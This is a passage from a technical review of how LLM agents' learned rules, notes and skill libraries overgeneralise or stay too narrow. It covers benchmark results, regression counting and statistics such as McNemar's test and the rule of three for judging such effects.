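A low score could also mean that the model lacked knowledge of the grouping or that the evidence was insufficient, and a high score could come from a lucky guess. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran four probes on every grouping with GPT-6-Luna. Two of the probes include a fixed hint that explains that labels stand for well-known named groupings and describes how to use the feedback.

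| Probe | What the model receives | Condition for keeping the grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Possible values, one round of feedback, the hint | It names the grouping and gets at least 80% of memberships right |
| Hidden | The label and the one example | It does not identify the grouping |
| Learnable | Practice feedback without the hint | It assigns between 1/6 and 2/3 of the unseen members to the label |
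| Solvable | Practice feedback and the hint | It gets at least 80% of memberships right |

The researchers measured breadth by running each finished program on inputs that added one value at a time. Applying the B8 rule to a record means leaving it out of the count, so a program's inclusion is the share of unseen members it leaves out, and its specificity is the share of non-members it counts.

### Lists, categories and guesses

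The researchers tested six learning methods with GPT-6-Luna and a stronger model, GPT-6-Sol. ACE maintains a playbook of separate items, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single set of notes after every attempt, and GEPA rewrites a prompt. EvoSkill builds a library of skills, and ReasoningBank retrieves general strategies. Training-Free GRPO is designed to store lessons from groups of attempts, but its acceptance rule accepted none. For comparison, one agent did no learning, and another kept all its practice programs and feedback in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

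| Method | Luna: cells solved | Luna: inclusion | Luna: specificity | Sol: cells solved | Sol: inclusion | Sol: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 1 | 94 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Raw history | 13 | 20 | 82 | 49 | 68 | 83 |
| ACE | 8 | 12 | 92 | 59 | 68 | 95 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 8 | 12 | 95 | 60 | 76 | 90 |
| GEPA | 3 | 6 | 96 | 37 | 48 | 66 |
| EvoSkill | 1 | 2 | 84 | 35 | 41 | 53 |
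| ReasoningBank | 3 | 9 | 51 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Training-Free GRPO | 0 | 2 | 94 | 2 | 6 | 46 |

With GPT-6-Luna, ACE passed 95% of the practice levels but solved only 8% of the cells that needed a rule. Its programs excluded 92.5% of the members revealed in practice but only 12.2% of the unseen ones. In the Star Alliance chain, ACE wrote in its playbook that Lufthansa and Thai Airways were in B8 and ITA Airways was not, and advised going by the airline's exact name. A list like this is enough to pass practice, but it doesn't identify unseen members. When Qiu and colleagues had a model classify the notes that ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet wrote, 91% contained only the values seen in practice or nothing useful about the label. Programs written from notes that contained only those values excluded 9% of unseen members. Programs written from notes that named the grouping or listed its members excluded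 89% and still kept 93% of non-members.

The learning methods lost some of what the model could infer when they turned the feedback into notes. GPT-6-Luna assigned 44% of the unseen members correctly when the researchers gave it the same feedback in a single prompt. Keeping a list could be sensible caution, since two members and one non-member are not much evidence, but the task had said that each label stands for a category.

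Qiu and colleagues also tried "rewarded practice", in which a list fails twice. From the second attempt on, practice included one of the two members that had been kept for the test, so a list built from the first round of feedback was no longer enough. ACE learned to exclude the newly revealed member in 93.5% of cases. Between ordinary and rewarded practice, inclusion on the one member still unseen went from 12.0% to 9.5% for ACE, from 4.5% to 4.0% for GEPA and from 11.0% to 14.0% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. These agents had added the new member to the list, and a longer list could still pass on the third attempt. The agent with the raw history improved much more, from 19.5% to 42.0%. It could see its earlier programs failing one after another, which is evidence against lists in general, whereas an updated list doesn't show how often it has needed updating.

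The agents lacked an assumption about what sort of rule to look for. Telling the update step only that labels stand for well-known named groupings raised ACE's overall accuracy by 19.0 points and Dynamic Cheatsheet's by 13.0. Instructions to decide on a category and apply it to every value, without that assumption, added only 2.5 and 2.2 points. In Mitchell's terms, the assumption rules out lists and improvised categories, and the feedback is then enough to choose among the remaining candidate rules. The near miss remains useful even when the agent knows the grouping's name. A solver given the names but no feedback kept only 58% of non-members, while ACE kept 88% with both.

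GPT-6-Sol often supplied the assumption itself. With this model, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet solved 59% and 60% of the cells, and 58% of their notes named the grouping or listed its members. But GPT-6-Sol also overgeneralised more readily than the weaker GPT-6-Luna. Without feedback, its programs kept only 39% of non-members, because they dropped values that fitted a guessed category, such as airlines based in Europe. Feedback corrected this when the method wrote the rule down. GEPA, EvoSkill and ReasoningBank all had lower specificity with GPT-6-Sol than with GPT-6-Luna. ReasoningBank was already too broad with GPT-6-Luna, keeping 51% of non-members. It retrieved advice such as inferring the full category behind an example, and the solver then excluded airlines based only on their descriptions.

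A learned rule can also become too broad after more rules are added. With GPT-6-Sol, Dynamic Cheatsheet correctly avoided applying the first rule in 99.4% of the cases outside its scope at level 1, but in only 77.5% at level 4, after three more rules were added. How often it applied the rule to cases within its scope hardly changed.

GEPA also overgeneralised in a way unrelated to the labels. In an early version of the experiment, it wrote a prompt that included the practice instruction to return the largest total. This overrode the test instruction to return a sum, and accuracy was 6.8%. The researchers then added a note warning GEPA that the required output might change, and the results in the table are from runs with that note.

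Each condition ran only once per chain, so small differences may be due to chance. ACE's 8% is about 16 cells out of 200, and GEPA's 3% is about 6. Cells from the same chain also tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same notes. The rise from 8% to 59% is far too large to be this kind of noise.

### Rules with exceptions

Many rules hold by default but have exceptions, and the broader the exceptions, the narrower the rule. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave models several small worlds, each with about ten objects, and a default such as "any object linked to one with property P has property Q, unless it is abnormal". Some objects in each world broke the default. The model had to write one formula defining "abnormal" that worked in every world it saw.

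A formula is invalid if it misses an object that breaks the default, because the default then applies where it is false. A formula that marks every object abnormal is always valid, but the default then applies to no object. Batzoglou therefore also counted how many more exceptions a valid formula marked than the minimum a solver could find. He then tested the same formulas on five fresh worlds from the same generator. The table gives results for four of the eleven models, with extra exceptions per world and formula size in symbols.

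| Model | Valid on worlds seen | Valid on fresh worlds | Extra exceptions, seen | Extra exceptions, fresh | Formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions on the worlds it saw by writing long formulas that handled those worlds case by case, but most of its formulas failed on new worlds. On problems where several models had found valid formulas, those longer than the generator's own formula stayed valid on new worlds 28% of the time, compared with 85% for the rest. Among the formulas that stayed valid, however, the number of unnecessary exceptions per world rose more for the shorter ones (by 0.95) than for the longer ones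 (by 0.52), a difference that validity rates alone would not show.

The kind of error also depended on what the model knew about each world. With complete information, the validity of Opus 4.6's formulas fell only from 100% to 87%, but the number of extra exceptions rose from 1.26 to 2.66 per world. When some facts were missing and the formula had to work however they turned out, validity fell from 99% to 49%, while the formulas that stayed valid gained only 0.25 extra exceptions per world.

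These validity figures are strict, because a formula counts as invalid if it fails in even one of five worlds. If failures were independent across worlds, 62% would correspond to a success rate of about 91% per world. The drop is unlikely to come from harder test worlds, because Batzoglou had added worlds to the problems specifically to defeat shortcut formulas and applied no such filter to the fresh ones.

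### Using expert rules as a yardstick

Outside a benchmark, we may not know exactly which instances a rule should cover. One solution is to compare the rule with an expert's rule for the same purpose. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) did this for Suricata, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a rule. Its system uses a language model to write rules from a recording of malware traffic. The system accepts a rule if Suricata can load it and it raises an alert on that recording but not on a collection of harmless traffic.

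Testing a rule on the recording it was learned from cannot show that the rule is too narrow. A rule that matches one web domain will fire on that recording but be useless once the malware's operators move to another domain. Testing on harmless traffic does reveal very broad rules, and adding that check cut false alarms from 0.128% to 0.006% of harmless recordings. But harmless traffic is an easier test of where a rule should not apply than traffic from a different kind of malware.

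Ur Rehman and colleagues grouped the recordings by malware family and tested the rules generated from each recording on the others. These rules fired on 58% of recordings from the same family and 9% of those from other families, while expert rules from a public collection fired on 55% and 7%. Samples from one family do not all behave alike on the network, and even the expert rules missed nearly half of them, so the 58% rate does not by itself show that the generated rules seriously failed to apply where they should.

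A rule can fire on the right recording but flag the wrong traffic within it. Expert rules also flagged 83% of the connections that the generated rules flagged in recordings from the same family, but only 38% in recordings from other families. The researchers conclude that the rules remain specific to their family, and the low firing rate supports this. However, when a generated rule did fire on another family, most of its alerts fell on connections that no expert rule had flagged. Some of these may be malicious activity that the experts missed, but the study cannot test this because it counts an alert as correct only if the expert rules also raise it.

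### Reading the rule itself

Inclusion and specificity only reveal errors on the instances that someone thought to test. If a system can state its rule, a person can also look for errors in the statement. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the abstraction puzzles described earlier in text form, it wrote about 137 rules that fitted all the demonstrations without capturing the intended idea. For about 76 of these rules, or 55%, o3 still gave the right answer on the new grid, so checking the answer alone would not have revealed the flaw.

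More test grids would help only if the learned and intended rules gave different answers on some of them. In one puzzle, the answer depends on which shape lies at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule fits the demonstrations and would also give the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids. A similar grid in which the bottom shape is not the sparsest would expose it. In another puzzle, o3 relied on one colour having a higher code number than another, which happened to be true in both demonstrations. Renumbering the colours would have exposed that rule without changing the puzzle.

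A stated rule is useful evidence only if the system follows it. When tasks were presented as text, the answer matched the stated rule in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The rules themselves varied more between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test cases three times, each model's rule was classified the same way in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. A stated rule is therefore better evidence about the answer it came with than about what the model will do next time. Classifying the rules also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them.

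Reading the rule can also show that something other than the rule caused a failure. When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time but produced the correct grid only 29.2% of the time. It often misread the grid's size or an object's position, which rewriting a correct rule would not have fixed.

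## Comparing results with and without the procedure

Measuring inclusion and specificity requires known members and non-members, which nobody has for a library of skills that can influence every step of every task. A more widely usable test is to run the agent on each instance with and without the procedure and compare the two results. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) sorts these pairs into four outcomes. The table shows the results for one skill library on 94 questions about US Treasury documents.

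| | Passed with skills | Failed with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without skills | 66 retained successes | 2 regressions |
| Failed without skills | 10 gains | 16 residual failures |

The agent answered 68 of the 94 questions correctly without skills and 76 with them. There were 10 gains and 2 regressions, so the net change (gains minus regressions) is 8 questions, or 8.5 percentage points, and the churn (gains plus regressions) is 12 questions. An average score shows the net change but not the churn.

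Overgeneralisation causes a regression when the agent applies a procedure to an instance that it would otherwise have got right. The pair counts as a residual failure if the agent would have failed anyway, or if a useful skill was too narrow to apply. Regressions therefore reveal only some of the cases where a procedure is too broad, and they can also have other causes.

### McNemar's exact test

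McNemar's exact test measures how easily chance could produce the imbalance between gains and regressions. If the procedure makes no difference to the pass rate, an instance whose outcome changed is as likely to be a gain as a regression, like a fair coin toss. Let n be the churn and m the smaller of the two counts. When the counts differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

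p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example, n is 12 and m is 2, so

p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 0.039

The test does not use the 82 questions whose outcome stayed the same. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious and prefer the mid-p version, which gives half weight to the observed split. In the example, this lowers p to 0.022.

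Both versions assume that the pairs are independent. *EconSkills* (2026) ran web agents on 100 task variants, three times each with and without a matching skill. The 300 pairs included 46 gains and 21 regressions, which gives p = 0.0031. But runs of the same variant tend to succeed or fail together, so these pairs carry less information than 300 separate tasks would, and the p-value is probably too low. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) avoids this problem by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, when it calculates confidence intervals.

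### What skill libraries break

Tank and Nama's full experiment covered 486 tasks, made up of the 94 Treasury questions and 392 spreadsheet problems from SpreadsheetBench. The three agents were MiniMax-M2.7 running in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Tank and Nama first ran each agent without skills and extracted recurring causes of failure from its logs. Three skill-writing programs, one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one of their own, then turned these causes into libraries of 3 to 23 skills. Each agent did every task once without skills and once with each library, making 486 × 4 × 3 = 5,832 runs.

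The eighteen comparisons showed 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions offset 59% of the gains. Every library caused regressions, from 2 in the best case to 41 in the worst. Because the skills came from failures on the same benchmarks, the gains may be larger than they would be on new tasks.

Libraries with the same net change can differ in what they break:

| Tasks and model | Library | Gains | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
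|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 17 | 15 | +2 | 32 |
| Treasury, GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 11 | 9 | +2 | 20 |
| Spreadsheets, Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 59 | 16 | +43 | 75 |
| Spreadsheets, Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI | 63 | 20 | +43 | 83 |

Both Treasury libraries raised the pass rate from 54.3% to 56.4%, but a firm whose staff already rely on the agent's correct answers might prefer the one with fewer regressions, 9. Counting only gains can also reverse a ranking. With Sonnet 4.6 on the Treasury questions, the OpenAI library had the most gains, 12, but its 7 regressions left a net gain of 5. The Anthropic library came out ahead with a net gain of 8, from 10 gains and 2 regressions.

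Five of the eighteen comparisons had p below 0.05. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about one such result, so Tank and Nama applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The example with p = 0.039 did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0028. Only three comparisons did, all with Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

### How a skill can turn a success into a failure

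Tank and Nama compared the logs of paired runs and identified three ways in which a skill might cause a regression.

A skill's description can change the agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. Tank and Nama call this effect osmosis. The harness keeps a short description of every skill in the context, and the full text enters only when the agent opens the skill. On a question about an average rate of customs duty, Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, 37.7%, without skills. With each of the three libraries it answered 38.8%, although it had opened none of the skills. The descriptions in all three libraries mentioned revised figures, and the model appears to have looked for a revised figure.

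A procedure can also override the agent's reading of its inputs, an effect called grounding displacement. Asked how much public-works spending differed between 1934 and 1946, MiniMax-M2.7 read the figures as 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With a skill library available, it opened two skills on navigation and arithmetic, followed them to a figure of 949 for 1934, and subtracted correctly from that figure to get the wrong answer, 542.

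Verification displacement occurs when an agent follows a procedure instead of checking its answer as it otherwise would have. On a question that asked for an absolute percentage change, the agent answered 4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. Checking the sign would have caught the error.

Tank and Nama attributed 59 of the 81 regressions on Treasury questions to grounding displacement, 14 to osmosis, and three to a combination of grounding and verification errors. Five remained unexplained, and they found no case of verification displacement alone. One of the two researchers assigned all the labels, and classifying the sign error under grounding shows how much the labels depend on judgement.

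A log can show where a run went wrong without showing that the skill was responsible. A reader may find a misread table in a failed run even if the failure was bad luck. On the customs question, the same wrong answer appeared with three libraries, which seems more convincing, but all three comparisons share a single run without skills. If the agent usually answered 38.8% even without skills and that one run was an exception, the logs would look the same. Tank and Nama recommend comparing runs with no library, with descriptions only, and with descriptions and full skills. Repeating each condition several times would also show how often the agent gives each answer.

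Adding a skill also makes the context longer. To separate the effect of a skill's content from that of the extra length, *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used a placebo, a text about office supplies roughly as long as the skills. Agents passed 68.3% of data-science tasks without skills, 67.5% with generated skills and 66.9% with the office-supply text. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that the skills' content helped or that the extra length did harm.

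*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different control. Across 528 sets of three matched runs, agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no help, 55.9% with a cleaned-up record of earlier runs, and 61.9% with a skill written from the same record. Since the record and the skill drew on the same experience, the 6-point difference between them comes from how it was presented. A language model judged that 65.7% of the skills worked mainly by giving the agent a usable sequence of steps or checks, and only 4.5% by supplying missing knowledge.

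In 10.0% of runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance. Often the skill was plausible but the agent followed it mechanically, missing a condition or keeping an assumption that no longer held. This is overgeneralisation, but the 10.0% does not measure its rate, because it also includes runs where the agent ignored good advice. A person checked the labels used to build the classification scheme and agreed with 95.8% of the groupings, but did not check the model's verdicts on all 1,584 runs. The model also labelled 0.8% of the runs that received no help as misapplying or ignoring guidance, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong.

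### Finding which skill does the harm

Comparing a whole library with no library doesn't identify the skill that caused a regression. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, estimate each skill's effect by including skills at random. For GPT-5.1 they had a library of 103 skills and 15 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. They drew 12 random selections, each including any given skill with probability 40%, and ran every task once with each selection. The effect of skill j on task i is

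effect(j, i) = pass rate on task i with skill j − pass rate on task i without it

The other skills are as likely to be present when j is included as when it isn't, so their effects cancel out on average.

One skill told the agent to check that names in a note matched its contacts before sending payment requests. Its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, −0.67 on tasks that used a single app, and −0.03 on average. Testing only the average effect would have missed both the benefit and the harm. Wang and colleagues also had a model split some skills in two and add conditions. For example, a rule to read every page of results was split into one rule for browsing or comparing items and another that told the agent not to read every page when buying a known item.

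Each estimate of a skill's effect compares about five runs with the skill to seven without it, so its standard error can be as high as 0.29. Wang and colleagues report that the effects of over 90% of skills varied by at least 0.40 across tasks. But with a standard error of 0.29, the highest and lowest of 15 estimates would typically differ by about 1.0 even if the skill did nothing. They confirm in their appendix that noise alone passes the 0.40 threshold almost every time, so the 90% figure is not evidence that skills' effects vary across tasks.

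Acting on the estimates provides better evidence. For each of 168 test tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the skills that had seemed harmful on similar tasks, and the pass rate rose from 69.9% to 77.4%. Removing the skills that had seemed most helpful lowered performance by 4.7 points. The estimates therefore seem to be informative when averaged over several tasks, but a single estimate is a poor reason to keep or delete a skill. An 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.30 on one task would require about 30 random selections.

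### Why results change when nothing else has

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same model, prompt and skills. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose its most probable next token, but runs can still differ. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that token may differ.

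In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by having an unchanged model answer the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. With 64 requests running at once, 16 verdicts changed between the two passes. When they sent the requests one by one, 4 still changed.

Agents take many steps, so a small early difference has more chances to change the result. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 on 980 web-development tasks in two set-ups that could differ only after a failed first attempt. The result of the first attempt still differed on 113 tasks (11.5%). In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 operations research tasks three times without skills. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. Average scores vary too. According to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, single-run scores can differ by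 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a researcher reports.

If an agent passes a task with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that two runs disagree is 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q is 50%, 18% when q is 90% and about 2% when q is 99%. On average, half of these disagreements look like gains and half like regressions, so noise increases the number of tasks whose result changes without shifting the net change. A raw count of regressions doesn't account for this, but McNemar's test does, because it compares the split between gains and regressions with the equal split expected if the procedure has no effect.

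This changes how to read Tank and Nama's 59%, because a library with no effect would have about as many regressions as gains, and regressions would then offset about 100% of gains without the library harming anything. If MiniMax-M2.7 were as unstable on spreadsheets as it was in *WatchPoint*, about 45 of the 392 results would change between two identical runs. Tank and Nama observed 86 to 97 changes with each library, so noise could account for roughly half. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent opened skill files on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, and each library had 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 regressions. An imbalance this small could easily be due to chance, though Tank and Nama attribute gains of this kind to the descriptions.

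Noise can create a false net gain if researchers use the same runs to choose where to apply skills and to score that choice. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) considers a rule that skips the skills on any task that the agent has passed three times without them. Suppose the agent passes a task 70% of the time, with or without skills. It will pass all three trials with probability 0.7³ = 34%, and its score under the rule will then be 100% instead of 70%. On average, this adds 10 points on that task from luck alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that skills had no effect, rules chosen in this way still appeared to gain 4.5 to 6.5 points. On the real data, they appeared to gain only 2 to 3 points, and none had a significant gain on fresh trials.

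### Building a measured null

Xu and colleagues recommend measuring the noise instead of assuming a value for it. A measured null is the result of running an unchanged system through the full evaluation and calculating the same statistics as for the changed one. Any gains or regressions in it are false. They used the method to study self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, but it works equally well for prompts and skills.

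The untrained model answered the same set of 200 problems in two evaluations, giving one answer per problem at temperature zero. Between the two, it appeared to gain 6 problems and lose 9. If a researcher had seen this result after training, they might have concluded that training destroyed more ability than it created. Xu and colleagues then sampled 128 answers to each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least 59% of the answers were correct and as unsolved if fewer than 41% were. Problems in between kept their earlier status. This left one false loss and no false gains.

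The null must follow the same design as the experiment. On another set of 1,163 problems, two evaluations of the untrained model produced 4 false gains and 5 false regressions. But the training experiments evaluated the model four times, which gave each problem more chances to change status. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the medians were 10 false gains and 8 false regressions.

Compared with this null, the losses from self-training were clearly real. STaR, which trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, raised average accuracy on the 1,163 problems from 55.0% to 60.6%, gaining 149 problems and losing 106. On 58 of the 106 lost problems, the share of correct answers fell by more than 23.4 percentage points, the largest change the untrained model showed on any problem in twenty comparisons.

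A single measurement of the null can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues took problems that the model had never solved in 128 attempts and counted how many it solved at least twice in another 128. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, none of 25 problems met this criterion, for an apparent false-positive rate of zero. The rate averaged 5.8% over all 110 ordered pairs of eleven evaluations. With only four evaluations, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, and nine were needed to keep it within 2 percentage points of the full estimate.

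These evaluations often take no additional compute, because every training experiment starts by evaluating the same untrained model. A study of skills could likewise run the no-skill condition several times and compare those runs with each other. Tank and Nama ran it only once per task for each agent, so their data cannot provide a null distribution.

### Why comparing regressions takes more data

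Two methods may have similar average scores even though one breaks more instances than it fixes. According to Xu and colleagues, showing this takes about ten times as much data as comparing averages, because only instances near the border between passing and failing are likely to change.

Xu and colleagues' pilot study had 112 problems and produced 24 gains and regressions. Regressions made up 42% of the changes under STaR and 54% under a method that trains on the model's majority answers. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 249 changes for each method, so they moved to the set of 1,163 problems, which produced 255 changes for STaR and 233 for the other method. Regressions made up 42% of the changes under STaR and 38% under the other method, which reversed the order seen in the pilot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41).

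By this standard, the two Treasury libraries with equal net changes are indistinguishable. Regressions made up 15 of 32 changes (47%) for one and 9 of 20 (45%) for the other. The difference in churn might also disappear if Tank and Nama repeated the runs.

### Separating a bad procedure from a measurement artefact

A regression too large to be noise can still come from how the experimenter runs or grades the system. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), Han and Kim tested whether optimising a prompt for correct answers makes the model worse at following the prompt's other requirements. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, measures and tests before the main runs. The largest effects came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The starting prompt told the model to reply with only a single JSON object (a structured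 text format), cite the supporting paragraphs, abstain if the paragraphs did not contain the answer, and keep answers short. The optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt, using a score based only on correct answers.

Compliance with the citation requirement became much worse on the preregistered measure. Han and Kim counted the items that met the requirement under the starting prompt but broke it under the optimised one, then subtracted the items that did the reverse. The net regression was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. Noise could not explain this, because two evaluations of the starting prompt produced new violations on at most 0.7% of items.

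But violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. In 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations (98.4%), Han and Kim's program had found no JSON object in the reply, and their rules counted an unreadable reply as violating every content requirement. The optimised prompts had led the model to reason before giving the JSON object, and a 200-token output cap often cut it off before it reached the object. Every unreadable reply was exactly 200 tokens long.

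Among items where both replies were readable, citation violations fell by 1.8 to 2.7 points. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because readable replies may come from questions that need less reasoning. Han and Kim therefore reran the same prompts with a 1,024-token cap and changed nothing else. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and a negative net regression is an improvement.

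| Measure | Token cap | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with no readable JSON | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Replies with no readable JSON | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Correct answers | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Net regression in citations | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
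| Net regression in citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With the larger cap, the regression in citations disappeared and MIPROv2 went from the least accurate optimiser to the most accurate. The remaining fault was that the optimised prompts led the model to write reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of replies, compared with 3% for the starting prompt. A program that accepts only JSON would reject these replies. The answers missing under the 200-token cap are an artefact of the test only if the system allows longer replies in use, and would be real failures in a product with the same cap.

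Misreading the cause can lead to a bad decision. Han and Kim also tried a filter that rejected any prompt with a net regression on an unscored requirement. Under the 200-token cap, it rejected all 21 optimised candidates for HotpotQA and kept the starting prompt, losing the whole gain in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model on solutions from a larger one. The trained model appeared to lose 177 problems, more than with any other method on the same set. But it had also picked up the larger model's wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the token cap had risen from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Among answers that were not cut off, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%.

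Grading software can also distort the comparison. In Tank and Nama's spreadsheet tasks, the grader could not calculate some modern Excel functions. On one task, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a correct formula both with and without skills, but the formula written with skills used one of these functions, so the pair counted as a regression. Tank and Nama recalculated the failed formulas from runs with skills in a full spreadsheet program and found that 226 of 663 were correct. This raised the pass rate for one GPT-5.4-mini library from 66.6% to 79.1%. The published pass rate without skills, 65.8%, was not corrected in this way, so comparing it with the corrected score would increase the difference from 0.8 points to 13.3.

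## How many validation instances it takes to see a failure

Even with sound grading, a validation set can miss a fault because it is too small. To find out how large it must be, we can consider one fixed procedure tested on a random sample of the instances it will be used on. The set can then miss a fault only through chance in sampling, not because of poor coverage or because the procedure was picked from many candidates and scored well by luck.

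### The chance of meeting a failure

Let f be the share of instances in use on which the procedure fails. One random instance passes with probability 1 − f. If the draws are independent, n instances all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), rounded up. The table also gives the number for a 99% chance.

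| Failure rate | Instances for a 95% chance | Instances for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In the refund example, the 24-hour rule failed on partly flown tickets, which were a tenth of the total. A random sample of 60 tickets would include none of them with probability 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.2%. If only one ticket in a hundred were partly flown, that probability would be 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%.

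The number of instances needed depends on the rate of visible failures. If the agent happened to handle half of the partly flown tickets correctly, f would drop from 10% to 5%, and a 95% chance of seeing a failure would take 59 tickets instead of 29. An unreliable grader also lowers the rate of visible failures. If the agent fails on 1% of instances and the grader catches only 60% of those failures, the same 95% chance takes 498 instances instead of 299.

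The same formula gives a bound on the failure rate when every instance passes. A failure rate is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

If all n validation instances pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. This bound is about 5% after 60 passes and about 1% after 300. It is slightly too high for small samples, giving 15% after 20 passes when the exact bound is 13.9%.

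This bound applies to the whole mixture and can be far too low for one kind of instance. Suppose an agent gets all 60 tickets right, and six of them were partly flown. For partly flown tickets, n is only 6, and the exact bound on the failure rate is 39%.

### Seeing a failure and noticing a fall in the average

A failure in the sample can go unnoticed because most optimisers use only the average score. Suppose the airline accepts any procedure that gets at least 90% of 60 random tickets right. The 24-hour rule has a true accuracy of 85.5%, but it gets 54 or more right about 21% of the time. Nearly all of those passing samples contain at least one partly flown ticket that the agent wrongly refunded, which anyone who read the failures would find.

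The difference is much greater for rarer failures. If one ticket in a hundred is partly flown, the rule's accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%. A sample of 299 tickets has a 95% chance of including at least one such wrong refund. Even an 80% chance of detecting the fall in average accuracy would take about 4,300 tickets, because the time-zone errors alone make the score vary by more than a point in smaller samples. Reading the failures therefore takes far fewer tickets, but it requires a person or program that can recognise what they have in common.

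### Error bars on one score

The usual measure of how much a score varies from sample to sample is its standard error. For a true accuracy a and n independent instances,

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n]

For a procedure that scores 70% on 40 instances, the standard error is √(0.21/40), or 7.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from 56% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many instances, and reducing it to one percentage point would take 2,100.

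*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing this number next to every score. The formula assumes that instances are independent, and related instances each add less information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a difference that appears to be two standard errors is really only one.

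The interval of 1.96 standard errors each way also assumes that scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor assumption for small samples, especially near 0% or 100%. For the refund agent's 57 out of 60, the formula gives an interval from 89.5% to an impossible 100.5%. For 60 out of 60, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, although by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Bootstrapping, which estimates the variation by resampling the observed results, doesn't fix this, because resampling 60 passes produces only passes.

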